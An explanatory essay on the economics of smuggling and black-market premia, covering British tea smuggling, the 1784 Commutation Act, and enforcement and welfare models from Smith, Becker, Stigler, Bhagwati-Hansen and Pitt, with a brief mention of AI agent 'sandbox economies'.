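# The Economics of Smuggling and Black-Market Premia as a Model of Boundary Leakage

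## What does it mean for an economic boundary to leak?

An economic boundary is a line, such as a country's customs border, that goods, money or services may cross only on terms an authority sets. The boundary leaks when people move value across it in violation of those terms. Economists who study smuggling, tariff evasion and black markets in currency explain such leaks by comparing the price difference across the boundary with the cost of crossing it illegally, including the chance of getting caught and the resulting loss.

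An economic boundary can also run inside a country. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described how revenue laws differed between French provinces, and how officers surrounded almost every province to enforce them. Britain had one system of taxes for nearly the whole kingdom, so traders had little to gain by smuggling goods between counties, and most goods moved inland without inspection.

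Researchers have begun to raise the same question about markets of AI agents, programs that buy, sell and negotiate for a person or firm. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which such agents trade with one another. It argues that a sandbox economy must be at least partly open to the human economy to have any value.

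### How a rule opens a price gap

Arbitrage means buying a thing where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Traders who do this tend to push the low price up and the high price down until the difference just covers freight, insurance and an ordinary profit. A rule at the border interrupts this process and leaves a price difference that legal trade cannot remove.

Suppose a crate of tea costs 10 dollars abroad and the official exchange rate is 10 pesos to the dollar. Ignoring freight, the crate reaches the border at 100 pesos. If the government charges a 50 per cent tariff (a tax on imports), legal tea sells for 150 pesos a crate, and anyone who brings in a crate without paying the tariff can sell it for nearly as much. The price gap, *g*, is the increase in a unit's value across the boundary as a share of its value on the near side, which here is 50 per cent.

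Now suppose the government replaces the tariff with a quota and licenses only 1,000 crates a year, though buyers would take 3,000 at 100 pesos. Sellers raise the price until buyers want only 1,000 crates, say at 150 pesos. The smuggler faces the same gap as before, but on legal crates the 50 pesos that went to the treasury under the tariff now go to whoever holds a licence.

A ban on tea cuts the legal supply to zero. The price may then double or barely move, depending on how badly people want tea and how hard it is to smuggle in. Any resulting price gap goes entirely to people who break the law.

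Exchange control works less directly. Suppose the country grows its own tea and the government requires exporters to hand over their dollars at the official rate of 10 pesos, while the unofficial rate is 15. Even with no tax on tea, a grower who exports a crate legally for 10 dollars ends up with 100 pesos, while one who smuggles the crate out and sells the dollars unofficially ends up with 150. The gap is again 50 per cent, but it now draws tea out of the country. It comes from the parallel premium, the percentage by which the unofficial price of foreign currency exceeds the official one.

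### Three ways across

A smuggler can go around a checkpoint or get through it by using false papers or bribing an official. Traders in Britain and its American colonies smuggled tea in all three ways, and James Fichter's history *Tea* has examples of each.

Going around customs was easy on a long coast. Captains bound for North American ports unloaded illegal cargo down the shore, then sailed on to the customs house and declared whatever was left, or claimed their ships were empty. In South Carolina, the operators of more than a hundred vessels described them as coasters trading within the province. Nobody inspected these vessels, and nothing stopped them from fetching tea in the Caribbean.

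False papers let a cargo pass through a legal gateway, such as a customs post. An agent at Dunkirk explained to his relatives how a Virginian ship might enter France with documents showing that it had come from the Channel Islands. In a larger fraud, merchants bought legal tea in London, shipped it to Ireland, claimed the tax refund for re-exports and smuggled the tea back in. Recorded exports to Ireland tripled, from an average of 301,000 pounds of tea a year in 1763–1767 to 924,000 in 1768–1772, and Fichter attributes much of the increase to this fraud. Smith thought the same abuse of refunds, which he called drawbacks, did more damage to the revenue than any other kind of smuggling. In the customs year that ended in January 1755, the government paid out £2,156,800 in drawbacks from gross receipts of £5,068,000.

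Bribery was routine in New York, where the customs house had one vessel, often out of service, and three men on foot. Smith gives a reason to expect bribery elsewhere too, writing that customs officers everywhere took more in perquisites than in salary, at some ports two or three times as much.

It is useful to distinguish the three routes because they have different costs. A second patrol boat makes a night landing riskier but does not hinder smuggling that relies on a forged certificate or a complicit inspector. Stricter policing of one route may therefore simply move the traffic to another, a shift economists call displacement.

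### British tea and the Commutation Act of 1784

In eighteenth-century Britain the East India Company held a legal monopoly on importing tea, and Parliament taxed the tea heavily. In 1767 a pound of bohea, a popular black tea, sold at the Company's London auction for 25 pence before tax and cost 53 pence after it. In Amsterdam it cost 22 pence. A smuggler who bought in Amsterdam and sold near the legal London price therefore had up to 31 pence a pound to pay for a boat, a crew and the occasional seizure. The taxed London price was 141 per cent above the Amsterdam price, and tax made up 28 of the 31 pence difference.

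Estimates of the resulting illegal trade vary, but none is small. The Company sold about 6.8 million pounds of legal tea a year for use in Britain between 1765 and 1774, and *Tea* conservatively estimates that smugglers brought in another 4 to 6 million. Liu (2006), in *The Dutch East India Company's tea trade with China, 1757-1781*, gives a range of 4 to 7.5 million from the middle of the century. But Liu also writes that Britain consumed 18 million pounds a year just before 1780 and that the Company imported only about a third of the tea. If that means a third of what Britons drank, the illegal part was closer to 12 million. Richard Twining, a London tea dealer quoted by the Boston Tea Party Ships & Museum, wrote in 1784 that smugglers had half the trade by the most moderate computation and two thirds by others. Twining was lobbying for a tax cut, so his upper figure deserves some caution.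 A 1975 article by Hoh-Cheung and Lorna Mui, listed in a bibliography from Exeter's Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, reconsiders the evidence on smuggling trends.

In 1767 Parliament tried and failed to undercut tea smugglers. Charles Townshend, the chancellor, removed an inland duty of a shilling a pound on black tea and on singlo, a green tea. This was roughly enough to let legal tea compete at the previous year's prices, when bohea sold for 3s at auction in London and 1s 11d in Holland. But the East India Company then cut its own prices too little. Its sales fell between 1769 and 1773, smugglers kept the market, and by 1773 it had 17 million pounds of unsold tea in its warehouses. Smuggling continued despite the tax cut because smugglers compete with the final price of legal tea, which includes the seller's monopoly margin as well as tax.

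William Pitt's Commutation Act, which took effect in September 1784, dealt with both parts. It cut the duty from 119 per cent of the value to 12.5 per cent, according to British Culture's online encyclopedia entry *Commutation Act 1784*. (Liu says only that the old rate was above 100 per cent.) It also required the Company to import enough tea for the home market, keep a year's supply in store, hold four auctions a year, and open the bidding at no more than its costs, with interest and insurance. At 1767 prices, a duty of 12.5 per cent would have brought bohea to about 28 pence in London against 22 in Amsterdam, reducing the price gap open to the smuggler from 31 pence to about 6.

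| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on tea | 119% of value | 12.5% of value |
| Company's tea imports | 54.5 million lb (the ten years before) | 228.8 million lb (last decade of the century) |
| European rivals' tea imports from China | 134.7 million lb (same period) | 38.5 million lb (same period) |

According to British Culture, tea smuggling almost disappeared in a very short time. Liu agrees that foreign smugglers could no longer make a profit. The import totals fit that account, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Legal sales would be a better measure than imports, and the later decade starts six years after the Act. War also disrupted both periods. Britain fought the Dutch from 1780 to 1784 and stopped their China trade, and the French invaded the Dutch Republic in 1795. Between the two decades, the Company's imports rose by about 174 million pounds of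 tea while its rivals' fell by only 96 million, so at least 78 million pounds of the increase must have come from people drinking more tea or from the Company's own re-exports. The first few years after the Act provide more direct evidence. The Company lacked the ships to meet the new legal demand and bought tea from the Dutch and other continental suppliers until 1788, so some of the tea that smugglers used to carry now came in through customs.

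Fichter adds that the lower tax brought in more revenue. The tea duty alone can hardly have done so at first. If imports roughly quadrupled while the rate fell to about a tenth of its former level, the duty would yield less than half its earlier revenue at unchanged prices. The Act also introduced new duties on inhabited houses, and the "commutation" in its name refers to this exchange of one tax for another. Pitt expected growing legal sales to make up the lost tea revenue over time.

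### Adam Smith on temptation and difficulty

Smith had set out the reasoning eight years earlier. He repeated Jonathan Swift's joke that in the arithmetic of the customs two and two sometimes make only one, and wrote that high duties on foreign goods had in many cases "served only to encourage smuggling" and had in all cases brought in less revenue than moderate duties would have.

Smith distinguished two reasons for the shortfall. People may buy less of an expensive good, or they may buy it from smugglers. In a modern comment on the passage, Econlib calls both "leakages" from the tax, but only smuggled goods cross the boundary against the rules. A fall in legal sales is not enough to tell which has happened. If people are buying less, Smith saw no cure except a lower tax. If they have turned to smugglers, the government can lower the tax to reduce the temptation, or improve administration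 to make smuggling harder. To improve administration, he proposed extending to customs the methods of the excise, the tax on home-produced goods. Importers would either pay the duty at once and open their private warehouses to inspection, or leave the goods in a public warehouse locked by an officer and pay when they took them out. Robert Walpole had tried something similar for wine and tobacco, but dropped the bill after an outcry that, Smith says, smuggling merchants helped to stir up.

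Smith held that penalties must rise in proportion to the temptation to smuggle, and he saw the result in France. The government there sold private financiers the right to collect the taxes on salt and tobacco. The tobacco tax was fifteen times the original price, against three times in England. The law was so harsh and the officers so watchful that a smuggler faced almost certain ruin, yet by Smith's account many people still found the temptation irresistible. France sent several hundred smugglers to the galleys every year and hanged a considerable number. Even so, the two monopolies brought the crown some 59 million livres a year under the leases that began in 1768. A state willing to pay for enforcement and to punish brutally can therefore maintain a very wide price gap and collect a large revenue from it.

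### The proposition, and three quantities to keep apart

Modern economists call Smith's temptation the price gap, *g*, and split his difficulty into three terms. The unit cost of crossing, *c*, covers transport, concealment and paperwork. The detection probability, *π*, is the chance that the authorities discover and punish a crossing. The penalty rate, *f*, is the fine as a share of the value carried, charged on top of confiscation. In this theory, the pressure on a boundary depends on the price gap, weighed against the cost of crossing and the expected penalty. Economists express this as a break-even formula, which predicts that evasion should rise when a tariff rises and fall when enforcement tightens, other things equal. They can test these predictions against customs records.

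The proposition assumes that other things are equal, and sometimes they are far from it. In the eighteen months after July 1767, when Townshend's refund made legal tea cheaper in the colonies, legal imports rose 42 per cent in Philadelphia and doubled in New York, as the proposition predicts. In 1770 the customs recorded only 147 pounds of legal tea entering New York and 65 entering Philadelphia. The Boston Tea Party Ships & Museum presents these figures as colonists avoiding the high cost of British tea. Fichter's explanation is better: merchants in both cities had joined a political boycott, while the duty on tea had not changed. Smith thought few people had scruples about smuggling where they could do it safely and without perjury, least of all under a government they suspected of waste. Loyalty and conscience are part of the cost of crossing, but they are hard to measure.

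The price gap, the amount that leaks and the size of the economy are different quantities. The price gap is measured per unit, here 31 pence on a pound of bohea. Inside value, *V*, is the total value produced or held within the boundary. If 5 million pounds of tea were smuggled into Britain each year, the middle of the estimate, *V* was about 11.8 million pounds of tea a year, worth roughly £2.6 million at the legal price of 1767. About £1.1 million of that leaked, so the leakage share, *s*, the fraction of inside value that crosses against the rules, was about 42 per cent.

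These quantities can change independently. If smugglers supplied half of the tea in the thirteen colonies, which Fichter treats as a low estimate, the leakage share there was a little higher than in Britain, but the amount was only about 373,000 pounds of tea a year because the market was much smaller. In France the gap on tobacco was enormous, but severe enforcement kept enough trade legal for the monopoly to be profitable. A larger market doesn't in itself change the profit on a smuggled chest, though it may raise it indirectly if smugglers can spread the cost of a ship or a standing bribe over more cargo. Inside value rose in Britain after 1784 as the Company brought in four times as much tea, but smuggling almost vanished because the gap on each pound had closed.

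## When does illegal crossing pay, and how much enforcement is worth buying?

Suppose a trader buys goods for 1 peso on the near side of a boundary and tries to smuggle them across. The crossing costs *c*, which the trader pays whether or not it succeeds. With probability 1 − *π* the goods get through and sell for 1 + *g*. With probability *π* officers find the goods, confiscate them and charge a fine of *f*. On average, then, the trader takes in (1 − *π*)(1 + *g*) and pays out 1 for the goods, *c* for the crossing and *πf* in fines. Smuggling pays when

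(1 − *π*)(1 + *g*) > 1 + *πf* + *c*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *π* and subtracting 1 gives the smallest price gap that makes the trip worthwhile:

*g* > [*π*(1 + *f*) + *c*] / (1 − *π*)

The 1 inside the brackets stands for the confiscated cargo. The formula divides by 1 − *π* because revenue from the cargoes that get through has to cover the cost of the ones that don't.

Suppose officers catch one crossing in ten, the fine equals the value of the goods, and transport and concealment cost 5 per cent of that value. The numerator is then 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.25, and dividing by 0.90 gives a break-even price gap of about 28 per cent. A smuggler would lose money on average under a 20 per cent tariff, but under the 50 per cent tariff on tea in the earlier example could expect to make about 20 pesos on a crate that cost 100.

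The formula compares smuggling with not trading at all. It also applies to the choice between smuggling and legal importing if legal traders compete hard, because the legal price then just covers the tariff and leaves a legal importer only an ordinary profit.

| Change from the starting case | *π* | *f* | *c* | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 | 5% | 28% |
| Double the crossing cost | 10% | 1 | 10% | 33% |
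| Double the fine | 10% | 2 | 5% | 39% |
| Double the chance of detection | 20% | 1 | 5% | 56% |

Doubling the chance of detection does much more than doubling the fine, because a smuggler whom officers catch loses the cargo as well.

By the same inequality, officers must catch a share (*g* − *c*)/(1 + *g* + *f*) of crossings to make smuggling unprofitable. With the same fine and crossing cost as above, they would have had to catch about 40 per cent of bohea cargoes in 1767, when the gap was 141 per cent. If the duty had been 12.5 per cent, the gap would have been about 28 per cent and they would have had to catch only one cargo in ten.

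The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay from 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility (the satisfaction from each outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what they could get by using their time and money elsewhere. On this view, some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, even though their basic motives are the same. The break-even formula is the special case of a risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average result.

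### What the fine depends on

The fine in the formula grows with the cargo. Suppose instead that the fine is flat. Let *G* be the profit from a successful crossing and *F* the smuggler's total loss if caught. With detection probability *π*, the smuggler expects to gain (1 − *π*)*G* and lose *πF*, so deterring the crossing requires *π* to reach *G*/(*G* + *F*).

If the fine *F* is 900, a detection probability of 10 per cent deters a smuggler who stands to gain 100. The probability has to be about 53 per cent for a gain of 1,000 and about 91 per cent for a gain of 9,000. If the fine is always nine times the gain, 10 per cent is enough whatever the gain. An authority that keeps the fine fixed as cargoes become more valuable therefore has to catch a larger share of them to deter smuggling.

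A flat fine also rewards traders who combine their loads. Ten separate crossings, each with a gain of 100, a one-in-ten risk and a fine of 900, bring in nothing on average. One crossing with a gain of 1,000 and the same risk and fine brings in 810 on average. Offenders have another reason to prefer a few large offences, according to Stigler (1974) in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If the chance of detection is *π* per attempt, the chance of at least one detection in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *π*)^*n*, which at 10 per cent reaches 65 per cent after ten attempts. Police also learn more about an offender's habits with each arrest. Stigler concluded that both the penalty and the chance of detection must rise with the size of the offence.

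The basis of the fine also matters in the theory of tax evasion. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to income tax. In their model a taxpayer decides how much income to hide, much as an investor decides how much money to put into a risky asset. *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (Slemrod and Yitzhaki 1999) presents a version in which hiding a dollar of income saves the tax rate *t* if it goes undetected. If the authorities detect it, the taxpayer pays the tax plus a penalty of *θ*. Some evasion is worthwhile whenever (1 − *π*)*t* exceeds *πθ*, where *π* is the probability of detection, so a higher tax rate makes evasion more attractive. With a penalty of 30 cents on each hidden dollar, preventing evasion requires a detection probability of 40 per cent at a tax rate of 20 per cent, and 67 per cent at a tax rate of 60 per cent.

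In 1974 Yitzhaki pointed out that many countries charge the penalty on the tax evaded, not on the income hidden. The condition then becomes (1 − *π*)*t* > *πθt*, and the tax rate cancels out. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, the break-even detection probability is 50 per cent whatever the tax rate. A higher tax still makes the taxpayer poorer, and if people take fewer risks as they get poorer, they will hide less income when taxes rise, which contradicts the view that high taxes encourage evasion.

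Yitzhaki's result applies only partly to smuggling, because confiscation and transport costs depend on the goods and not on the duty. If officers seize the cargo and also impose a fine of *k* times the evaded duty, smuggling pays when the tariff *g* exceeds (*π* + *c*)/[1 − *π*(1 + *k*)]. With *π* at 10 per cent, *k* at 1 and *c* at 5 per cent, the threshold is about 19 per cent. A risk-neutral smuggler has no incentive to evade a lower tariff, and each point above the threshold adds 0.8 points to the expected profit. An importer who understates a price on an invoice may be closer to Yitzhaki's case. If customs releases the goods and charges only the missing duty plus a multiple of it, the tariff rate has almost no effect on whether evasion pays.

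### Why some traders stay honest

These formulas predict far more evasion than there is. Slemrod and Yitzhaki report that in the 1990s the United States audited about 1.5 per cent of tax returns and charged a civil penalty of about 20 per cent. At those rates, a taxpayer who evades a dollar of tax gains about 98 cents on average, so the formulas imply that almost everyone would cheat. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that only about 17 per cent of income tax went unpaid.

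Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* offers several explanations. The audit rate is a poor guide to the chance of detection for most income, because employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority. A worker who leaves out a salary will almost certainly be caught, while cash earnings are much easier to hide. People may also believe that audits are much more common than they are. And some people would feel guilty about cheating. Sandmo treats this guilt as an extra tax on evasion, so the ordinary gain must exceed the expected penalty by some margin before they start to cheat.

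The last two explanations apply directly to smuggling. A trader who overestimates the number of patrols is deterred as if the estimate were correct, and one with scruples needs a wider price gap before smuggling. The point about employers applies roughly to goods carried by a shipping company, because customs can compare the company's records with the importer's declaration. Goods in a private boat are more like cash earnings, since there is usually no separate record to check.

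Conscience may explain why some traders never smuggle, but not why a smuggler would also pay duty on part of a cargo. If the chance of detection and the cost of smuggling each unit were the same at every quantity, a risk-neutral trader would smuggle either everything or nothing. In practice, both tend to rise with the quantity smuggled, because the safest landing places and most trusted contacts can handle only so much and a large illegal load is harder to hide.

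*Smuggling, Camouflaging, and Market Structure* (Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, 1988) models importers who hide smuggled goods among legal ones. The larger the hidden share, the smaller the chance that each hidden unit gets through. The only penalty is confiscation. Suppose an importer brings in 100 crates of tea at 100 pesos each, the duty is 50 pesos a crate, and tea sells for 150 pesos a crate. Hiding a crate costs 5 pesos, and the chance of losing it is half the hidden share, so an importer who hides 30 per cent of the crates loses 15 per cent of those hidden, on average.

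| Crates hidden | Chance of losing each | Duty avoided | Cost of hiding | Expected loss from confiscation | Net gain over honest trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 1,500 | 150 | 675 | 675 |
| 60 | 30% | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 7,500 | −3,000 |

The importer does best by hiding 30 crates and paying duty on 70. Hiding 60 would eliminate the whole gain, because each additional hidden crate increases the risk to all the others. A trader in this position stops well before the point where smuggling no longer pays on average.

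In this model, honest firms can survive alongside smugglers if smuggling costs some firms more than others and there are few enough smugglers to keep the domestic price at or above the full cost of legal imports. Costs differ because managers with experience, or with relatives among suppliers and officials, can arrange a crossing more cheaply. If firms with low smuggling costs can enter freely, they push the price below the full cost of legal imports and drive the honest importers out.

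Fausti (1991), in *Smuggling and Parallel Markets for Exports*, explains the mixture of legal and smuggled exports by differences in firms' attitudes to risk. An exporter who pays the export tax earns a guaranteed profit, while one who smuggles earns more on average but may be fined. Risk-averse firms smuggle only if the extra expected profit exceeds the risk premium, which is the compensation they want for the uncertainty. Fausti approximates this premium as half the variance of the profit multiplied by the firm's degree of risk aversion.

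Suppose smuggling adds 110 to a firm's profit but carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 1,000. The expected extra profit is 10, with a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000², or 90,000. Under the common assumption that risk aversion is inversely proportional to wealth, a firm worth 10,000 needs an expected gain of at least 4.50 to accept this risk, so it smuggles. A firm worth 2,000 needs 22.50, so it trades legally, even though it faces the same prices, officers and fine. As enforcement tightens, the most risk-averse smugglers return to legal trade first.

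Both explanations probably hold in real markets, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. A large trading house may smuggle because it has better contacts or because it can more easily absorb the loss from a seizure.

### How much enforcement to buy

An authority could stop nearly all smuggling if it spent enough. Stigler thought police could solve most crimes, at enormous expense, if they pursued offenders as tenaciously as they had pursued the English train robbers. That money could go to other uses, so he defined the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance a society believes it can afford. An authority should therefore keep spending until the last peso prevents a peso's worth of harm.

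Suppose a patrol boat costs 1 million pesos a year. The first boat prevents 4 million pesos of harm, the second 2 million, the third 1 million and the fourth half a million. The authority should buy two or three boats, since the third only breaks even. A fourth would reduce smuggling further but leave the country half a million pesos worse off. A well-run customs service can therefore still leave some smuggling. Becker framed the same question as "how many offenses should be permitted".

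To work out how much enforcement is worth buying, Becker adds up three costs to society: the harm from offences less the offenders' gains, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. A fine moves money from the offender to the treasury and, apart from collection, uses up almost nothing. Prison takes guards, buildings and the prisoner's working time, so it costs society more than it costs the prisoner. If officers caught every offender, the best fine would equal the harm from one more offence plus the cost of catching the person who committed it. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be about ten times as large to keep the expected fine the same.

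The rule is difficult to apply, partly because people disagree about the harm. Stigler doubted that society places any value on a criminal's gains, and asked for evidence that it does so for murder or arson. His objection is weaker for smuggling, which supplies buyers with goods such as untaxed tea. The harm from a smuggled crate, if any, depends on whether the country gains from cheaper goods. A patrol that only diverts traffic to another route also prevents less harm than its seizures suggest.

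Enforcement agencies rarely measure whether more enforcement would be worth its cost. Stigler's example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which inspected 12,625 plants in fiscal year 1966 to check fur and textile labels. It settled 213 cases at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead, or about $6,000 a case. Those figures don't show whether the commission should have inspected twice as many plants or half as many. Customs seizure counts have the same defect, because seizures can rise either when officers work harder or when there is more smuggling to find.

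Stigler added that agencies tend to ignore the costs they impose on the people they regulate. Opening a container delays the importer, who has usually done nothing wrong. Slemrod and Yitzhaki estimate that the total resource cost of collecting American taxes is probably about 10 per cent of the revenue.

### Rare checks and very large fines

Inspectors cost money, but raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, *πf*, an authority can halve the checks, double the fine and keep the same deterrent for less money. Becker concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is to make detection extremely rare and punishment extremely heavy. He suggested that English-speaking countries had moved towards such a policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because voters saw the cost of policing but not the cost of harsh sentences.

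When officers catch a smaller share of smugglers, the fine has to rise more than proportionally to keep the same break-even price gap, because confiscation also becomes rarer. In the starting case, officers catch one crossing in ten, the fine equals the value of the cargo, and the break-even gap is 28 per cent. If they catch only one in a hundred, the fine must rise to about 21.5 times the value of the cargo to keep the gap at 28 per cent.

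Few smugglers could pay a fine of that size. A trader whose entire wealth is five times the value of the cargo can lose at most that wealth plus the goods, which lowers the break-even gap to about 11 per cent. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell 1991) shows that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below the wealth of most. The authority has to check more often to deter poorer offenders, and with more frequent checks it no longer needs a ruinous fine to deter rich ones. It could instead imprison people who cannot pay, as France did when it sent salt and tobacco smugglers to the galleys, but imprisonment costs the state more than fines do.

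Risk aversion can also weaken the case for rare checks with large fines. Becker thought it strengthened that case, since cautious people fear a small chance of ruin more than a large chance of a modest fine. According to the entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008) in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, an authority can deter such people with a lower expected fine, but it then collects less money from those who still offend. The lost revenue reflects the distress of living with the larger risk, and it can exceed the savings on enforcement.

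Stigler's main objection was that very heavy punishments leave no harsher penalty for worse offences. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he wrote, the thief may as well take 5,000. Economists call the extra penalty for a worse offence marginal deterrence. A smuggler who faces ruin for a single chest of tea has no reason to stop at one chest, little reason not to shoot at the officers, and good reason to offer an officer a very large bribe.

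Any real system also punishes some innocent people, and large fines make these mistakes more expensive. Suppose officers wrongly condemn one honest cargo in a thousand, perhaps over a clerical error. If the importer loses the goods and also pays a fine equal to their value, the risk costs an honest importer about 0.2 per cent of each cargo's value. With a fine of 21.5 times the value, it costs about 2.3 per cent, which amounts to a tax on legal trade. Stigler noted that convicting the innocent also weakens deterrence, because honesty no longer fully protects people from punishment. Judges and juries who see this danger may refuse to convict. Becker accepted that this would raise the cost of obtaining convictions, and could make moderate fines and regular checks the cheaper policy.

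Whether offenders respond more to the chance of punishment or to its size is an empirical question. Becker cited judges who thought certainty mattered more, and two 1960s studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that compared rates of seven serious crimes across American states. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where sentences were longer, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. This evidence is fairly weak. States with a lot of crime may have overstretched police who solve fewer cases, which would produce the same pattern without any deterrence. The number of offences is also the denominator of the conviction rate, so errors in counting offences make high crime and low conviction rates appear together. Burglars and car thieves also may not behave like importers.

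Becker inferred from the studies that criminals like risk, since in his model only people who like risk respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage change in its severity. Smugglers can respond this way without liking risk if the law confiscates their cargo. More frequent checks then increase the expected loss of goods as well as the expected fine, so a risk-neutral smuggler responds more to an increase in the probability of detection than to an equal percentage increase in the fine alone.

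Fausti's model suggests that the best enforcement method depends on the offender. He supposed that criminals who do not mind risk run goods across the border at night, while cautious, otherwise legitimate firms falsify invoices. If so, more patrols should deter the night smugglers at least as well as higher fines, and higher fines should deter the firms better than more inspections. This result depends on that guess and on the fine being the offender's entire loss. If customs also seizes the goods, more inspections may deter even a cautious firm better than a larger fine.

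## Does smuggling make a country richer or poorer?

An authority deciding how much smuggling to prevent needs to know how much harm smuggling does. In *A theoretical analysis of smuggling*, a working paper that appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1973, Bhagwati and Hansen (1971) showed that smuggling ordinary goods past a tariff can make a small country (one that buys too little to affect world prices) poorer, and that in some cases it must. Many economists had thought such smuggling did no harm, because a tariff makes a small country poorer by stopping people from buying things that are cheap abroad, and smugglers undo part of that loss.

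### Bhagwati and Hansen's model

In the model, a country makes two goods, exports one and imports the other. Legal traders exchange exports for imports at the world price. They also pay the tariff, but the government returns the revenue to the public, so the tariff uses up no resources. Smugglers make the same exchange at a worse rate, because they spend resources on longer journeys and concealment. A smuggler who spends 20 pesos to avoid a duty of 50 gains 30, but the country has used up 20 pesos' worth of labour and transport that a legal import would not have needed. The smuggler's cost in the break-even formula also includes fines, which only move money to the treasury.

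Bhagwati and Hansen compared smuggling with a customs union, a group of countries that drop tariffs on each other's goods but keep them on everyone else's. A union creates trade when a partner supplies goods that members would otherwise have gone without or made at home at a higher cost. It diverts trade when members switch from a cheaper outside supplier to a more expensive partner because only the outsider's goods face the tariff. Smuggling can create trade by lowering prices, and it diverts trade when goods that would have come through customs arrive by a more expensive route.

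Suppose a country grows no tea and buys it abroad at 100 pesos a crate. With a tariff of 50 pesos a crate, legal tea costs 150 pesos and people buy 100 crates a year. Each one-peso cut in the price raises sales by two crates a year, and nobody would pay more than 200 pesos a crate.

| Rule on tea | Resources used to smuggle a crate | Price | Legal crates | Smuggled crates | Country's gain or loss from smuggling |
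|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff of 50 | 10 | 110 | 0 | 180 | +600 |
| Tariff of 50 | 20 | 120 | 0 | 160 | −1,100 |
| Tariff of 50 | 50 | 150 | 60 | 40 | −2,000 |
| Ban | 50 | 150 | 0 | 100 | +2,500 |

In the first two rows, smugglers undercut legal importers and drive them out. If smuggling costs 20 pesos a crate, the 100 crates that would have come in legally cost the country an extra 2,000 pesos. The lower price also brings in 60 more crates, which cost 120 pesos each and are worth 135 on average to buyers, for a gain of 900. The country loses 1,100 pesos even though tea is cheaper. If smuggling costs 10 pesos a crate, the gain from the extra tea exceeds the waste. The break-even cost is a little above 13 pesos, far below the tariff. This is why Bhagwati and Hansen's Theorems I and III give no general ranking of welfare with and without smuggling when smuggling eliminates legal trade,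 whether the cost of smuggling is constant (I) or rises as more people smuggle (III).

In the third row some importers still pay the tariff, so the price must still be 150 or they would lose money. Buyers therefore pay the same price for the same amount of tea. Smugglers enter until their costs have risen to match the tariff, and then they make no profit. The treasury loses 50 pesos on each of the 40 smuggled crates, and the smugglers spend the same amount getting them ashore. This is why smuggling must lower welfare when it coexists with legal trade under a non-prohibitive tariff (Theorems II and IV). Bhagwati and Hansen wrote "the fewer smugglers, the better" about this case, since a single smuggler with no competitors would stop before costs had risen so far and would waste less.

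A prohibitive tariff stops all legal trade, as a ban does, which leaves no legal imports for smuggling to divert. People buy smuggled tea only if they value it at more than its full cost, so smuggling must raise welfare (Theorem VIII).

Governments may also use a tariff to reach a target for home production. Suppose the country does grow tea, and its growers will produce the target amount only at a price of 150 pesos. The price then has to be 150 with or without smuggling, so smuggling cannot create trade by lowering it. Smuggling still makes some imports more expensive to obtain, so it hurts the country (Theorem X). If smugglers can bring in any amount at a cost of 20 pesos a crate, the price falls to 120 and no tariff can achieve the target.

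### Legal trade as cover

The finding on coexistence matters most for policy because smuggling and legal trade in the same good usually exist side by side. It implies that a government could make its people better off by strictly enforcing even a foolish tariff. Pitt (1979), in *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia*, objected that the finding did not fit the facts. In Indonesia in the 1950s and 1960s, exporters sold rubber legally while they or others smuggled it, and the domestic price was well above what a legal exporter could earn after tax. Legal exporters were apparently selling at a loss, which cannot happen in Bhagwati and Hansen's model.

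Pitt argued that firms trade legally to hide their smuggling. Much of the smuggled rubber left official ports in daylight, with false weights, grades or invoices. A firm that bought a lot of rubber but declared almost none would attract inspectors, so firms declared some to hide the rest.

Suppose rubber sells abroad for 100 rupiah a kilo and the export tax is 40. A firm buys 100 kilos, declares 50 and smuggles 50, and hiding the smuggled half uses up a tenth of its value. The firm earns 3,000 rupiah on the declared rubber and 4,500 on the rest, or 75 a kilo on average. Competition between exporters raises the price they pay growers to 75. At that price, the firm loses 15 rupiah on each kilo it declares and makes 15 on each kilo it smuggles. Pitt called the difference between the domestic price and the legal return the price disparity. Here it is 15 rupiah, or 25 per cent of the legal return.

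For imports the disparity runs the other way, and the domestic price falls below the world price plus tariff. The tea importer in the previous section hid 30 of every 100 crates, at a cost of 5 pesos each, and made more than an honest rival. If any firm can do the same, competition pushes the price down from 150 pesos to about 143. People then buy about 114 crates instead of 100, based on the demand figures above. Buyers value the extra 14 at about 660 pesos more than they cost abroad, and firms spend about 180 pesos hiding 36 crates. The country therefore gains about 480 pesos, even though smuggling and legal trade coexist.

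This assumes that customs sells the crates it seizes. If it burned them, the country would lose about 130 pesos instead. Pitt also did not claim that smuggling always helps. Bhagwati and Hansen's model is the special case of Pitt's model in which legal trade provides no cover for smuggling.

In Pitt's model, a customs service that could stop all smuggling at no cost might still collect more export tax by letting some through, because smuggling raises the domestic price, which encourages growers to produce more, and legal exports may grow too. Pitt also applied the model to quotas. Traders fill a quota legally first because that is the cheapest route, so smuggled goods add to legal trade rather than replace it. Smuggling can then make the country richer, but it may still make it poorer if an extra unit costs more to smuggle than to make at home.

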